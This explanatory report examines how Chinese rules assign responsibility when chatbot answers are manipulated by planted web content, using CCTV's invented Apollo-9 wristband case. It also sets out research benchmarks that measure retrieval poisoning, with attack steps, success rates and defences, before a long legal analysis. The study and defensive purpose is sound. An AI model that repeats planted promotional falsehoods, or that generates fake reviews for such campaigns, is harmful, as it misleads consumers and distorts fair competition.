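# How Chinese rules assign responsibility for manipulated generative AI outputs

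## How an AI answer is manipulated, and who takes part

Generative AI chatbots answer many questions by searching the web and summarizing the pages they find. Anyone who gets false pages into those search results can therefore change the answer, and in China an industry now does this for paying businesses. When the answer misleads someone, Chinese courts and regulators have to decide who is responsible: the company running the chatbot, those who hosted or supplied the pages, the marketing firm that planted them, or the business that paid. In the best-known example, the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) used its annual Consumer Rights Day gala on 15 March 2026 to show AI services recommending a smart wristband that does not exist.

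An industry insider invented the wristband, the Apollo-9, to show CCTV's reporters how the trade works. CCTV's finance channel published its own account of the test, which 环球网 reposted as *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?*. The insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System on a shopping site and typed in made-up specifications. The program wrote more than ten promotional articles, with fake customer feedback and a forged score that ranked the band first in its industry, and posted two of them to accounts he had set up on self-publishing platforms. Two hours later he asked one AI model what the Apollo-9 was like. The model praised its health monitoring, repeated the phrases "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life", and concluded that the band suited middle-aged and elderly users and health enthusiasts. Its source was an article posted that morning from the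 insider's own account.

That question already contained the product's name. For a harder test, the insider published 11 articles over three days: eight posing as expert reviews, two as industry rankings and one as a user's review. He then asked models only to recommend a smart health wristband, and two put the Apollo-9 near the top of their lists.

Other reports do not separate these stages clearly. Cheng (2026) writes in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* that the reporters invented the band and that two models recommended it within hours. China Media Project (2026), a research group that follows Chinese media, says the technique embeds hidden instructions, but the broadcaster's text mentions only ordinary-looking promotional articles. A second CCTV version, 环球网's *3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”,你搜索的答案可能是广告*, gives the same figures as the first, and the broadcaster's figures are the more reliable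 ones.

The test is weak evidence because CCTV did not name the models or report how often the insider asked or how many other models he tried without success. Cheng reports that ByteDance said its chatbot Doubao was unaffected, while Alibaba said the core reasoning capability of its Qwen model was not affected. Alibaba's reply does not settle whether Qwen's answers were affected, because a model that reasons well can still summarize a false page. The wristband was also not the first such product. In February, 浙江法治报's *GEO“口碑”两极 AI搜索遭遇信任危机* (2026) described a journalist who had invented a smart cup whose name puns on "all fake". Within hours, several mainstream AI services recommended it, with a false shop price.

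### Training, retrieval and the look of agreement

The insider's software takes its name from generative engine optimization (GEO), which means preparing and placing online content so that AI services find, cite or recommend it. GEO is the successor to search engine optimization and is lawful when the content is true and readers can recognize that it is commercial. Poisoning means planting false or misleading material where a model will learn from it or retrieve it, to change the model's answers. Chinese officials use the word more loosely. In a notice covered by 王 (2026), the Ministry of State Security treated poisoning as a threat to national security as well as to commerce, and China Media Project traces how the term has merged with older Party language about ideological contamination.

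Material can reach a model in two ways. The first is training, in which a developer feeds the model an enormous collection of text and the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, adjust to fit. False text can have a lasting effect, but only if the developer happens to collect it, and the effect appears only once the newly trained model goes into use. 科技日报 (2025), the Science and Technology Daily, cites research in which training data containing just 0.01% false text raised harmful output by 11.2%. It adds that careless collection, as well as deliberate planting, can pollute a dataset. In a report on Anthropic's study of poisoned training data, Nolan (2025) quotes preliminary evidence that continued training on clean, curated data weakens the effect.

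The second way to manipulate an answer is through retrieval, the step in which an AI service searches the web or a database for material. The service gives the model the text of the retrieved pages along with the user's question, and the model writes its answer from both, without any change to its parameters. A planted page can affect answers as soon as the search tool lists it, and stops affecting them when it drops out of the results. In *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation by 北京青年报 (Beijing Youth Daily), Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology compares this to giving the model a doctored reference room. He thinks "brainwashing", the trade's preferred term, needs quotation marks because the manipulation usually has no lasting effect on the model.

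The Apollo-9 answers almost certainly came from retrieval, because no developer retrains a public model within two hours of a blog post, and the first model's source was the post itself. Retrieval and training are connected over time, since a false page that stays online for months may end up in a developer's next training set.

Repetition helps manipulators at either stage. If several retrieved pages make the same claim in similar words, a model that compares them finds agreement but cannot directly verify who wrote them. The insider said he used 11 articles, written from different angles, so that the model could cross-check them against one another. Eight experts praising one wristband might persuade a human reader in the same way, unless the reader noticed that none of them exists. Lian uses the term "synthetic consensus" for copies of one original that pass for independent sources. But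 a page that a service has collected does not automatically shape its answers. Wang Sheng, who works on copyright at the news site People's Daily Online, told 北京青年报 that services clean, sort and weight what they gather, and that cheap promotional articles may end up as noise.

### From the client to the user

The chain begins with a client, a business that pays to appear in AI answers. Wang Dingtao, who follows the trade for a Beijing industry alliance, told 北京青年报 that the most eager buyers are small and new brands that cannot afford advertising on the big platforms. Makers of health products, physiotherapy devices and cosmetics are eager too, because their margins are high and their industry standards are immature. Some clients want to make a rival look worse. The man behind the Liqing software, whom CCTV identifies only as Li of Lisi Culture Media, confirmed on camera that smearing a competitor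 was possible.

The client hires a GEO firm. One firm in the broadcast claimed more than 200 clients in a year and a top-three place on any AI platform. Prices range from 3,600 to 32,800 yuan for three months, according to press reports that China Media Project collected. A GEO firm typically asks chatbots the same questions before and after its campaign, and considers the job basically done once the brand appears with the expected description. Li's company differs slightly because it sells a tool that lets clients do the work themselves.

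The next participants are media intermediaries, the agencies and websites that place articles for a fee. Li said that sites that made hardly any profit before the boom now publish hundreds of articles a day at a few dozen yuan each. Content platforms host self-publishing accounts. Chinese press reports cited by China Media Project name Douyin, Bilibili and Baidu's Baijiahao as platforms that the most easily poisoned models draw on heavily. Account holders, intermediaries, platforms and dataset publishers are all content suppliers, meaning that they supply or host the material a model uses.

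The AI service then searches for sources, selects among them and writes the answer. The company that offers the service to the public is the provider. Providers differ in how they treat sources. According to Zhang Dezhi of the China Advertising Association, DeepSeek ranks government sites and central media as core sources and treats self-publishing accounts without news credentials as high-risk. On 17 October 2026, DeepSeek opened its search tool to developers and said that the tool filters out GEO manipulation. The columnist 寻空 (2026), in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信*, points out that announcing a filter does not mean being able to recognize every manipulation.

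The user at the end of the chain gets a single fluent paragraph, where a search engine would have shown a page of links, some of them marked as advertisements. According to the Beijing Youth Daily, if the user complains, the brand blames its service company, the service company says it only optimized content, and the platform says it only crawled what was already online.

In the wristband test, the insider acted as the client, the GEO firm and the account holder, and no consumer lost money. In an ordinary case, several companies stand between the person who wants the false claim made and the person who believes it, and each company may know only its own part of the chain.

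### What controlled experiments add

Researchers have since measured the kind of manipulation that CCTV demonstrated. The closest match to the wristband is FORGE, a Chinese-language benchmark from *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026). Luo and Chen took 225 real products in 15 categories, ran a live web search for each and saved the first ten usable pages. In the top three pages, they replaced the leading real brand with an invented one and left the rest of the text almost unchanged. They then gave all ten pages to a model, asked for a recommendation, and counted the manipulation as successful if the answer contained the invented brand. They edited only saved copies, so no false page reached the public web.

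All twelve models failed some of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest failure rate, at 13.3% of products, and Mistral's Ministral 3 had the highest, at 73.8%. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed on 51.6%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on 47.6%, and three of Alibaba's Qwen models on between 31% and 46%. Being larger did not make a model safer; Gemini 3.1 Pro failed about three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. The average failure rate was 81.7% for restaurants and 22.8% for phones and computers, a gap Luo and Chen link to how much models have already learned about the real brands in a category.

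In the paper's tests, a single altered page fooled the two most vulnerable models in 27% of cases when it was the top search result, but only 1–4% of the time in any lower position. The sites that rank first are also the ones where outsiders can most easily publish. In just over half of the searches, the top result came from a forum, blog or similar site where any account holder can post.

These percentages measure what a model does once the false pages have reached the top of its results, not how often a GEO firm gets them there. FORGE also ran the models in the researchers' own pipeline, so it did not test the Doubao or DeepSeek apps with any filters those companies may run. The pages date from April 2026, so the rates may not hold for later models or a changed web.

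Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, measured the missing step, though in English and on different systems. Deep-research agents run many searches for one question and write a long report with citations. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. For each topic, the researchers picked the user-written page that came up most frequently, often a Reddit thread, and inserted about 13 words promoting something fictitious into the search snippet the agent received for that page. As in FORGE, they did not change the live web.

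The altered snippet reached the agent in 57–76% of runs. When it did, the report named the fictitious product or service in 38–51% of cases. For Co-STORM, the snippet arrived in 60.6% of runs and about half of those reports repeated the name, so the attack succeeded in 30.7% of all runs. The attack hardly worked on some topics, because no user-written page came up often enough to be worth altering.

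All three systems wrote with GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, and the team chose topics on which agents were likely to consult user-written pages. Zhang and colleagues did not attack any commercial product. They only counted citations from OpenAI's and Google's deep-research services, and found that user-written pages made up 0.4% of OpenAI's citations and 12.1% of Google's. The Google figure shows that the service is exposed to such pages, but does not show that anyone could fool it.

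Most clients sell something real, so in *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested genuine products that were a poor fit for the user's request. They built 600 shopping cases and rewrote one seller-controlled source at a time in 22 ways, for instance by leaving out a limitation or presenting a sales page as an independent buyer's guide. In the worst result, the unsuitable product entered the top three 83.2 percentage points more often, though typical effects were smaller. Unlike a test with an imaginary wristband, this design covers cases where the product exists and the false impression may come from an omission.

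It is not settled how much a provider can do against this manipulation. When Luo and Chen told the models to distrust unfamiliar brands, the average failure rate rose by 10.5 points. Two filters that required corroboration caught at least 90% of the fakes but also removed roughly two thirds of the legitimate recommendations. Moving edited publications ahead of user-written pages helped every model tested, but removed only about a sixth of the fakes. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for a defence that retrains the ranking step and gives the model written guidance on using sources. The defence cut the average success rate of seven rewriting methods from 50.32% to 6.20%. Those attacks kept the original facts and changed only the presentation, so the result does not carry over directly to invented products, but it is evidence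 that providers can do something about manipulation.

### Telling manipulation from the model's own error

Language models also make false statements without anyone manipulating them. An answer is manipulated if someone placed material so that the model would use it, and the answer would have been different without that material. FORGE compared answers with and without planted text. An invented brand appeared in 5 of 1,680 answers when the models received no web pages, and in none of 275 when they received unaltered pages. The planted text accounts for nearly all the other appearances of invented brands.

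In an intermediate case, the source is wrong but nobody meant to deceive a machine. Zhang and colleagues recall that Google's AI Overviews once recommended putting glue in pizza sauce after picking up an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. The error came from a retrieved page, but there was no client or GEO firm to hold responsible.

One answer can mix all of these. In FORGE, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both recommended a fictitious screen protector and added praise found in none of the altered pages, including a claim about repeated drop tests. The smart cup's false price may have originated in a similar way. Anyone judging a real answer therefore has to check each claim separately. "Quantum entanglement sensing" can be traced to the insider's articles because a model would be unlikely to produce that phrase on its own. If no source mentions a drop test, the model added it, even if someone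 planted the product's name.

Evidence for this exercise disappears quickly. Lian told 北京青年报 that an answer led astray today may be back to normal tomorrow, and Wang Sheng warned that the references shown to a user may not include every source that shaped the text. A personal blog, aritang, reports that chatbots now correctly call the Apollo-9 a fabrication, and says this is because news coverage of the gala has crowded out the original articles. If so, the models have not become better at detecting fakes, and asking them the same question again proves little about what they said in March. A dated copy of the original answer, its listed sources and the pages they refer to is much stronger evidence.

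### Three kinds of legal responsibility

Chinese law can hold the people in the chain responsible in three ways. Administrative responsibility is owed to the state, and a regulator can order a correction, impose a fine or suspend a business for breaking a rule. Such regulators include the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) for online content and AI services, and the market regulator for advertising and competition. Civil responsibility is owed to whoever was harmed, who can ask a court to stop the conduct and award compensation. Criminal responsibility arises when the conduct is serious enough to be an offence, and can lead to prison. Each kind can apply without the others, so a regulator may fine a GEO firm over a product that nobody bought, even though no one would have a loss to claim for in court.

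## Deciding which measure covers which participant

A regulator can act against a company only under a rule that applies to it. Three sets of rules may apply to a manipulated AI answer: the algorithm recommendation provisions of 2022, the deep synthesis provisions of 2023, and the Interim Measures for generative AI services, also of 2023. All three are departmental rules, which ministries and agencies wrote under existing statutes without a vote by the national legislature. Each assigns duties to particular roles, such as "provider" or "user". A company that fits none of the roles in a measure has few or no duties under it, even if the company planned the false answer.

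### The measures and their roles

The CAC issued the algorithm recommendation provisions with the market regulator, the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The provisions took effect on 1 March 2022 and apply to anyone who uses "algorithmic recommendation technology" to provide internet information services in mainland China. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Translation*, list five types of this technology: generative or synthetic, personalized recommendation, ranking and selection, search filter, and dispatching and decision-making algorithms. The list is open-ended. The lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, count search ranking and shopping recommendations among the covered services. The provisions have no article defining their terms. A provider is whoever offers such a service, and users are the people who receive the information.

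The deep synthesis provisions have been in force since 10 January 2023 and come from the same agencies, without the market regulator. Deep synthesis means using deep learning, virtual reality and similar techniques to create text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. Many people associate the term with face-swapping, but the Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) also list "question-and-answer dialogues", so an ordinary chatbot counts. Article 23 separates three roles:

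- A service provider is an organization or individual that provides deep synthesis services.
- A technical supporter is an organization or individual that provides technical support for those services.
- A user is an organization or individual that uses the services to "make, reproduce, publish, or transmit information".

The official text of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022) applies only to services within the People's Republic, but Article 2 of the English translation lacks this limit.

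The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) have been in force since 15 August 2023. Seven Chinese central government bodies issued them: the CAC, the planning agency, the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries responsible for industry, public security, education and science. Article 22 defines a provider as an organization or individual that offers services based on generative AI, including those it offers "through programmable interfaces and other means". A programmable interface, or API, lets another company's software send questions to a model and receive answers. A user is an organization or individual that uses the services to generate content. The measures have no category for technical supporters, so a company that only supports someone else's service under the deep synthesis provisions may have to count as a provider here or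 fall into neither category.

### Services offered to the public

The Interim Measures apply only to services that generate content for the public in mainland China. The CAC's first draft, from April 2023, was wider. Han Kun Law Offices' line-by-line comparison, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), shows that the draft also named the development of generative AI products. The final Article 2 dropped this and added an exclusion for companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. In *平衡与发展*, 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) think the change spares developers much of the compliance work during research and reassures firms that want AI for their own staff.

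Suppose a retailer's buyers ask an in-house chatbot which wristbands to stock, and it recommends the Apollo-9. The retailer is not a provider under the Interim Measures, but it would become one if it put the same chatbot on its shopping site. The other two measures do not expressly exclude internal tools, but they cover only "internet information services", and a tool for a company's own employees is probably not one. A service sold only to business customers is a less clear case because the Interim Measures do not define "the public". A regulator could argue that a product any business can buy is offered to the public.

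A generative AI service run from abroad is covered if it serves the mainland public. Under Article 20, the CAC can have other authorities take technical measures against a foreign service that breaks the rules. A foreign company that offers nothing in the mainland is presumably not covered, even if some residents find a way to reach its chatbot. A mainland company that builds a public assistant on a foreign model is itself a provider.

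The same goes for a company that builds on another Chinese company's model. If a shopping app sends its customers' questions to a model through an API and shows them the answers, the app's operator is a provider because it offers generated text to the public, even though another company trained the model. The model's developer may also be a provider, because Article 22 expressly includes services offered through an API. Under the deep synthesis provisions, the developer is a technical supporter. A developer that only publishes a model for download is harder to classify, because it runs no service and the provisions do not make clear whether a download is "technical support".

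In practice, regulators also distinguish between models and the products built on them. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports that 48 generative AI services completed filing in January and February 2026, while 46 AI applications or functions completed a separate registration. Identifying the provider behind an answer therefore means looking for the app's operator as well as the model's developer.

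### One chatbot under all three measures

Assuming that the service that praised the Apollo-9 was an ordinary chatbot open to anyone in mainland China, its operator is a provider under three sets of rules. The Interim Measures apply because the service generated text for the public. It is also a deep synthesis service because it used a deep learning model to answer questions. Finally, it searched the web, selected some pages over others and gave the user information based on them, and the algorithm recommendation provisions list both search filtering and ranking.

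A chatbot that answers from its parameters alone, without web search, may also fall under all three, because "generative or synthetic" algorithms are on that list too. The case is much clearer for a chatbot that searches the web.

The overlap is deliberate. The Interim Measures refer providers to the deep synthesis provisions for labeling generated images and video, and to the algorithm recommendation provisions for filing algorithms. None of the three replaces the others, so the operator has to satisfy them all.

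### Placing the participants

The table applies these definitions to the wristband chain. It treats the parts that the insider combined as separate companies.

| Participant | Measure and role | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Client that wants the wristband promoted | None | Paying for promotion is not providing or using an AI service. A client that generates the articles itself is a user. |
| GEO firm that writes with a chatbot | Deep synthesis provisions and Interim Measures: user | It uses a service to generate text, which it then publishes. |
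| GEO firm that writes by hand | None | It neither offers nor uses generative AI. |
| Seller of the Liqing program | Deep synthesis provisions and Interim Measures: probably provider | It sells article generation to any buyer. This assumes that the program runs on generative AI. |
| Account holder that only posts the articles | None | Posting finished text does not require a deep synthesis service. |
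| Media intermediary | None for placing articles | It arranges publication. It becomes a user if it also generates text. |
| Self-publishing platform | Algorithm recommendation provisions: provider | It ranks or recommends posts to readers. Storage alone would not be enough. |
| Company running the chatbot | All three: provider | It searches, selects and generates an answer for the public. |
| Separate developer that supplies the model by API | Deep synthesis provisions: technical supporter. Interim Measures: provider if the API is open to the public | It makes the chatbot's answers possible but may never deal with the person asking. |
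| Person who asks about wristbands | Interim Measures: user. Algorithm recommendation provisions: protected user | The question causes the service to generate text, and the person receives the result. |

The Liqing program is the most uncertain entry. CCTV presented its seller as part of the GEO trade, but buyers run the program themselves. If a generative model writes the articles, the seller is offering text generation to the public, whether it trained the model or pays for someone else's API. A GEO firm that writes articles for its clients and delivers only the finished text is in a different position, because its clients do not run any program themselves.

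The table omits two other suppliers because there is no evidence that they took part. A company that sells web search to chatbot operators, as DeepSeek now does for developers, may be a technical supporter, since the chatbot could not find current pages without that service. A dataset publisher might also count if the definition is read broadly enough to include supplying training text, but the definition gives no examples. An ordinary website whose pages end up in a dataset has surely not agreed to support anything.

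### The GEO firm as a user

The AI rules can thus apply least to the person most responsible for a planted falsehood. The clearest example is Article 14 of the algorithm recommendation provisions, which forbids the use of algorithms to "manipulate topic lists or search result rankings". The translation by Toner and colleagues shows that this ban applies to algorithmic recommendation service providers, so it would cover a platform that rigged its own rankings. It does not bind a marketing firm that feeds false pages into somebody else's ranking system, because the firm is not a provider, even though the quoted wording sounds like a description of the GEO trade.

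Publishing what a chatbot wrote also doesn't make the firm a provider of generative AI, because its readers get an article and no means of generating anything. The firm is a user, though, and the general obligations in Article 4 of the Interim Measures apply to using AI services as well as providing them. The firm has to obey the law, follow commercial ethics and respect other people's rights, and it must not generate prohibited content, which includes "fake and harmful information".

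The deep synthesis provisions are more specific:

- Nobody may use a deep synthesis service to produce or publish information that laws or administrative regulations prohibit, to disturb the economic order, or to harm others' lawful rights.
- Users may not make or spread fake news. It would take some stretching to call a wristband review news, so this adds little here.
- The service has to verify a user's real identity before letting the user publish through it.
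- Nobody may use technical means to delete, alter or conceal the labels that mark content as AI-generated.

The ban on removing labels is the only rule a regulator can enforce without first finding another breach. Most of the rest depend on other laws. To show that a fake expert review is prohibited information, for example, a regulator will usually have to show that it breaks advertising or competition law, which already gives the regulator a case. Users are also secondary in the penalty articles. Article 21 of the Interim Measures penalizes providers, and Article 22 of the deep synthesis provisions penalizes providers and technical supporters. If a user breaks the rules, the direct consequence is that the service may warn it, restrict its functions or close its account.

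User status still matters for evidence. A provider that discovers illegal use must keep the relevant records and report to the authorities, and those records may show who ordered eight fake expert reviews of a product. The provider holding the records may not be the one whose chatbot repeated the claims, because a firm can write the reviews with one service and target another.

If the firm hired students to write the same eight reviews, none of the three measures would cover the firm, even though the falsehood, the client and the effect on the chatbot would be the same. A test that depends on the writing tool therefore cannot be the main way of dealing with GEO firms, and Chinese lawyers mostly rely on other rules. Ge (2026), in *论生成式引擎优化的经济法规制*, sorts GEO into four types, from improving sources to interfering with models, and bases the legal response on false-publicity rules, duties to identify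 advertising and unfair competition law. 陈 and 朱 (2026), in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, argue that the law has no real gap for invented rankings and reviews, and that the difficulty is in classifying new conduct and dividing responsibility. They add that false publicity can be unlawful even if no AI service cites it.

GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, a note for advertising lawyers, is more optimistic about the AI rules. It concludes that the Interim Measures and the algorithm recommendation provisions, combined with advertising, competition and consumer law, could easily prohibit common GEO practices. That is right for the laws as a group, but the AI rules alone mostly govern the company whose AI was manipulated and leave the firm that manipulated it to the market regulator.

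### Drafts and changes in 2025 and 2026

China has no national AI law that could change these roles. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported this in November, when the planning agency promised to speed up work on one. The proposal from Zhejiang University scholars that Caixin covered in October has no official standing. The GEO standards described in Pentzek's *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (2026) are voluntary and give nobody a new legal role.

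Regulators have also added measures on human-like AI, which took effect in July 2026, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The draft, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), covered services that imitate human personality for emotional interaction. A companion app that recommends a wristband might have to follow these measures too, but a plain search assistant would not.

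A National Data Administration draft, reported in Yicai's *国家数据局征求意见* (2026) on 26 November, calls AI companies "technology providers". The Interim Measures treat the provider as a producer of content, so the new label suggests that the company is further removed from the answer. The draft would also let a company cite reasonable precautions as grounds for reducing or removing its liability. It does not amend the definition in Article 22 of the Interim Measures.

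The most important proposal for GEO firms would revise the 2000 general rules on internet information services, which are part of the legal basis for both the algorithm recommendation and the deep synthesis provisions. The new draft has a section on services that use AI, but its general articles would change more for the marketing industry. Article 24 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026) would bar users of internet services, as well as providers, from spreading false or misleading information that disrupts the economic order. Those users include anyone with a blogging account, whether or not a chatbot wrote the post.

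Article 26 would forbid any organization or individual from running fake rankings, comments and reviews, or from using multiple accounts to publish prohibited content in bulk. One item is worded too broadly, since it lists publishing, deleting and recommending information as disruptive acts, which read literally would describe every website. Article 30 would forbid anyone from knowingly supplying software, advertising, payment or other help for such conduct. It could apply to the seller of the Liqing program and the intermediaries that place articles, if a regulator could prove they knew about the conduct they were helping.

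The CAC took comments on this draft until 2 August 2026. The draft is not binding until a final version takes effect, so anyone judging a later answer has to check whether the revision was in force on the day the material went online.

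## Judging the model provider's regulatory duties

The company running the chatbot that praised the Apollo-9 is a provider under all three measures, so regulators can hold it to the duties in each. Most of these duties concern what the company did before or after the answer, such as filing its algorithm, cleaning its training data and handling complaints. Few concern the answer itself, and Chinese lawyers disagree about how much these require. An inspector may find several breaches, or none, before deciding whether the false answer was itself a breach.

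### Filing, assessment and training data

An inspector would probably first check the provider's security assessment and algorithm filing. Article 17 of the Chinese central government's Interim Measures requires both if a service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The measures do not define this phrase, but it is hard to argue that a general chatbot open to everyone falls outside it. The CAC's April 2023 draft required an assessment and filing for every generative AI product offered to the public. A provider that fails to make a required filing breaches Article 17 even if all its answers are true, and a complete filing is no defence for any particular answer.

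The current national standard for these services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, so it does not bind providers as the measures do. But its introduction links it to filing, testing and evaluation (*Cybersecurity Technology*, English translation by CSET, 2026), which gives providers a strong reason to follow it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter requirements in such a competitive industry.

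The standard lists 31 kinds of safety risk, from inciting subversion to unfair competition. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them, and an assessor draws at least 1,000. At least 90% of the model's answers must be free of every listed risk. The bank needs at least 50 questions on false and harmful information, but only 20 on unfair competition. A model could easily pass without being asked about any unknown product.

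Article 7 requires providers to use training data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and personal information, and take effective measures to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. The standard sets numerical thresholds for some of these duties. Before collecting from a source, the provider checks a random sample, and if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", it must not collect from that source. It samples again after collection and filters all the data before training. In a manual check of at least 4,000 items, at least 96% must pass.

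These limits would not reliably keep out the wristband articles. A source can be an entire domain name, and 11 fake reviews on a large blogging platform would not bring the platform close to 5%. Far smaller shares of false text can affect a model, so a dataset could pass every check and still contain enough planted material to do so.

The record-keeping rules are more useful to an inspector. A companion standard, GB/T 45652-2025, requires providers to record the web address of each site they collect from, according to Han Kun's (2026) review of training data risks. With those records and the collection dates, a provider can check whether it collected from a site after a planted article went up. Article 19 requires the provider to explain its training data and algorithms when regulators ask.

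### How the accuracy duty changed

The provider's duty to get answers right became much lighter between the draft and the final text. Cai Peng (2023), a lawyer at the firm Zhong Lun, set the two versions side by side in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* and judged the final duties more restrained. These are the changes that matter most for a manipulated answer:

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final Interim Measures |
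|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Generated content must be true and accurate; the provider takes measures against false information (Article 4(4)) | The provider takes effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make content more accurate and reliable (Article 4(5)) |
| Forbidden falsehoods | False information, and content that may disrupt economic or social order (Article 4(1)) | False and harmful information, among other content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit (Article 4(1)) |
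| Responsibility for output | That of the producer of the content the product generates (Article 5) | That of a producer of online information content, "in accordance with law" (Article 9) |
| Training data | The provider can guarantee its truth and accuracy (Article 7) | The provider takes effective measures to improve its truth and accuracy (Article 7) |
| Correcting bad output | Filter it, and retrain within three months so that it does not recur (Article 15) | Promptly stop and remove illegal content, correct the cause and report (Article 14) |

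Under the draft, an inspector could have found the provider in breach because the Apollo-9 does not exist and the answer was therefore false. Under the final text, the inspector has to examine what the provider did, including how the service ranks its sources, whether it checks claims about unfamiliar brands, and whether anyone has measured if those checks work. A provider with serious safeguards can comply with Article 4(5) even if a false answer gets through, but a provider with no safeguards is in breach even if it has not yet given a false answer.

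"Effective" does set a minimum, since a safeguard that catches nothing is not effective. But providers can't reasonably be required to catch everything. The FORGE filters that caught nearly all the invented brands also blocked most legitimate recommendations, and a shopping assistant that can't recommend most real products isn't reliable either.

The national standard also judges providers by their effort. They must use technical measures to reduce errors and bring answers closer to common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception". According to the assessment method in CSET's translation, the assessor checks whether the provider's technical plans contain such measures. Seriously inaccurate content is one of the 31 listed risks only for services with higher safety requirements, such as medical or financial information. The standard sets no maximum error rate for ordinary shopping advice.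 Mainstream perception also offers little guidance on a new product if a GEO firm has written all the available material about it.

The draft rules banned false information in itself. The final wording is most naturally read as covering information that is both false and harmful, and it ties the ban to content that other laws already prohibit. If a chatbot overstates a real wristband's battery life by a day, the claim is false but probably not prohibited. Inventing health functions and recommending them to elderly people comes much closer to being prohibited.

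### Illegal output, reports and complaints

Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem and report to the authorities. The draft covered any output that fell short of the measures' requirements, whether the provider noticed it or a user reported it. The final text covers only illegal content. It also drops the draft's three-month deadline for retraining and adds the duty to report.

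An inspector relying on Article 14 has to name the law that the chatbot's answer broke. This is harder than naming the law broken by the published articles it drew on, because a client normally pays for those articles, while nobody has paid the provider. The inspector also needs to know when the provider discovered the problem and what it did next.

In *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任*, the Tsinghua law professor Cheng Xiao (2026) explains that Article 10 of the deep synthesis provisions requires a provider to check both what users enter and what the service produces, with software or human reviewers. The provider must also maintain a library of features for recognizing illegal and harmful information, keep network logs, and handle and report what the checks find. The logs may help show what a chatbot answered months ago if a user's screenshot is incomplete or missing.

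Article 14 gives retraining as an example of a correction, but retraining is a poor remedy for most planted falsehoods. If the false claim came from a retrieved page, it was probably never in the model's parameters, so the provider needs to block the page or rank it lower. The article allows this because it refers to "measures such as" retraining.

陈 and 朱 argue that a single answer from the model proves little about whether a correction worked, and that regulators should not demand that a false claim vanish in every situation. They would look at whether the source pages have been removed or corrected, the results of repeated tests over a period, and how far the claim is still spreading.

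A provider can also learn of a problem from complaints. Article 15 requires it to offer an easy way to complain, publish its procedures and time limits, handle complaints promptly, and give feedback on the result. Under the national standard, an assessor tests whether the complaint channels work and checks the provider's handling records against its published time limits. If a user reported the Apollo-9 answer with a link to the insider's article and the provider did nothing for a month, the provider would have broken Article 15. It could then hardly claim under Article 14 that it had not discovered the problem.

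The provider must also act against users who break the law with its service, which may include a GEO firm that uses the chatbot to write fake reviews. Cai's comparison shows that the draft was again more specific, listing online hype and improper commercial marketing among the reasons to suspend or end a user's service. The final Article 14 refers only to illegal activities and lets the provider begin with a warning. As a result, the Interim Measures no longer mention the GEO trade's typical misconduct.

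### Whether a content producer answers for every falsehood

Under Article 9, providers "shall assume responsibility as a producer of online information content", in the translation published by the Library of Congress (2023). If that makes a provider answerable for every false output, an inspector need not ask about safeguards or complaints.

This strict reading has real support. Article 9 has no exception for text that came from someone else's page, and it does not mention knowledge or fault. Article 4(1) likewise simply forbids generating the listed content, while the duties on discrimination and accuracy in the same article require only "effective measures". The drafters evidently chose not to write a similar duty of effort for false and harmful information. An official question-and-answer text, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, also lists the spread of false information among the problems that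 led to the measures.

Cheng Xiao also argues from control. Because the provider chooses the data, designs the algorithm and trains the model, he regards the output as the provider's own act and rejects the view that it merely passes on other people's information. He cites the scholar Yao Zhiwei, who similarly argues that a traditional search engine provides a link, whereas an AI search service rewrites what it finds, and even the parts of an answer that come from a website have gone through the model. On that view, the company that praised the Apollo-9 edited the insider's claims and published the result.

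Under the narrower reading, a producer is responsible only for breaching duties set out in law. Article 9 includes the words "in accordance with law", which the draft's version of the sentence lacked. These words suggest that other rules define a producer's duties. Other articles would also make little sense under the strict reading. Requiring measures to improve accuracy would be pointless if every inaccuracy were already a breach, and a duty that begins when the provider discovers illegal content implies that some will appear before anyone notices.

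The 90% pass mark in the national standard is weaker evidence for this view than it seems. The test measures what the model produces before any further processing, so a provider may still be expected to filter out some of the remaining 10% before users see it. A model must reach 90% to pass the assessment, but reaching it doesn't make the remaining bad answers lawful.

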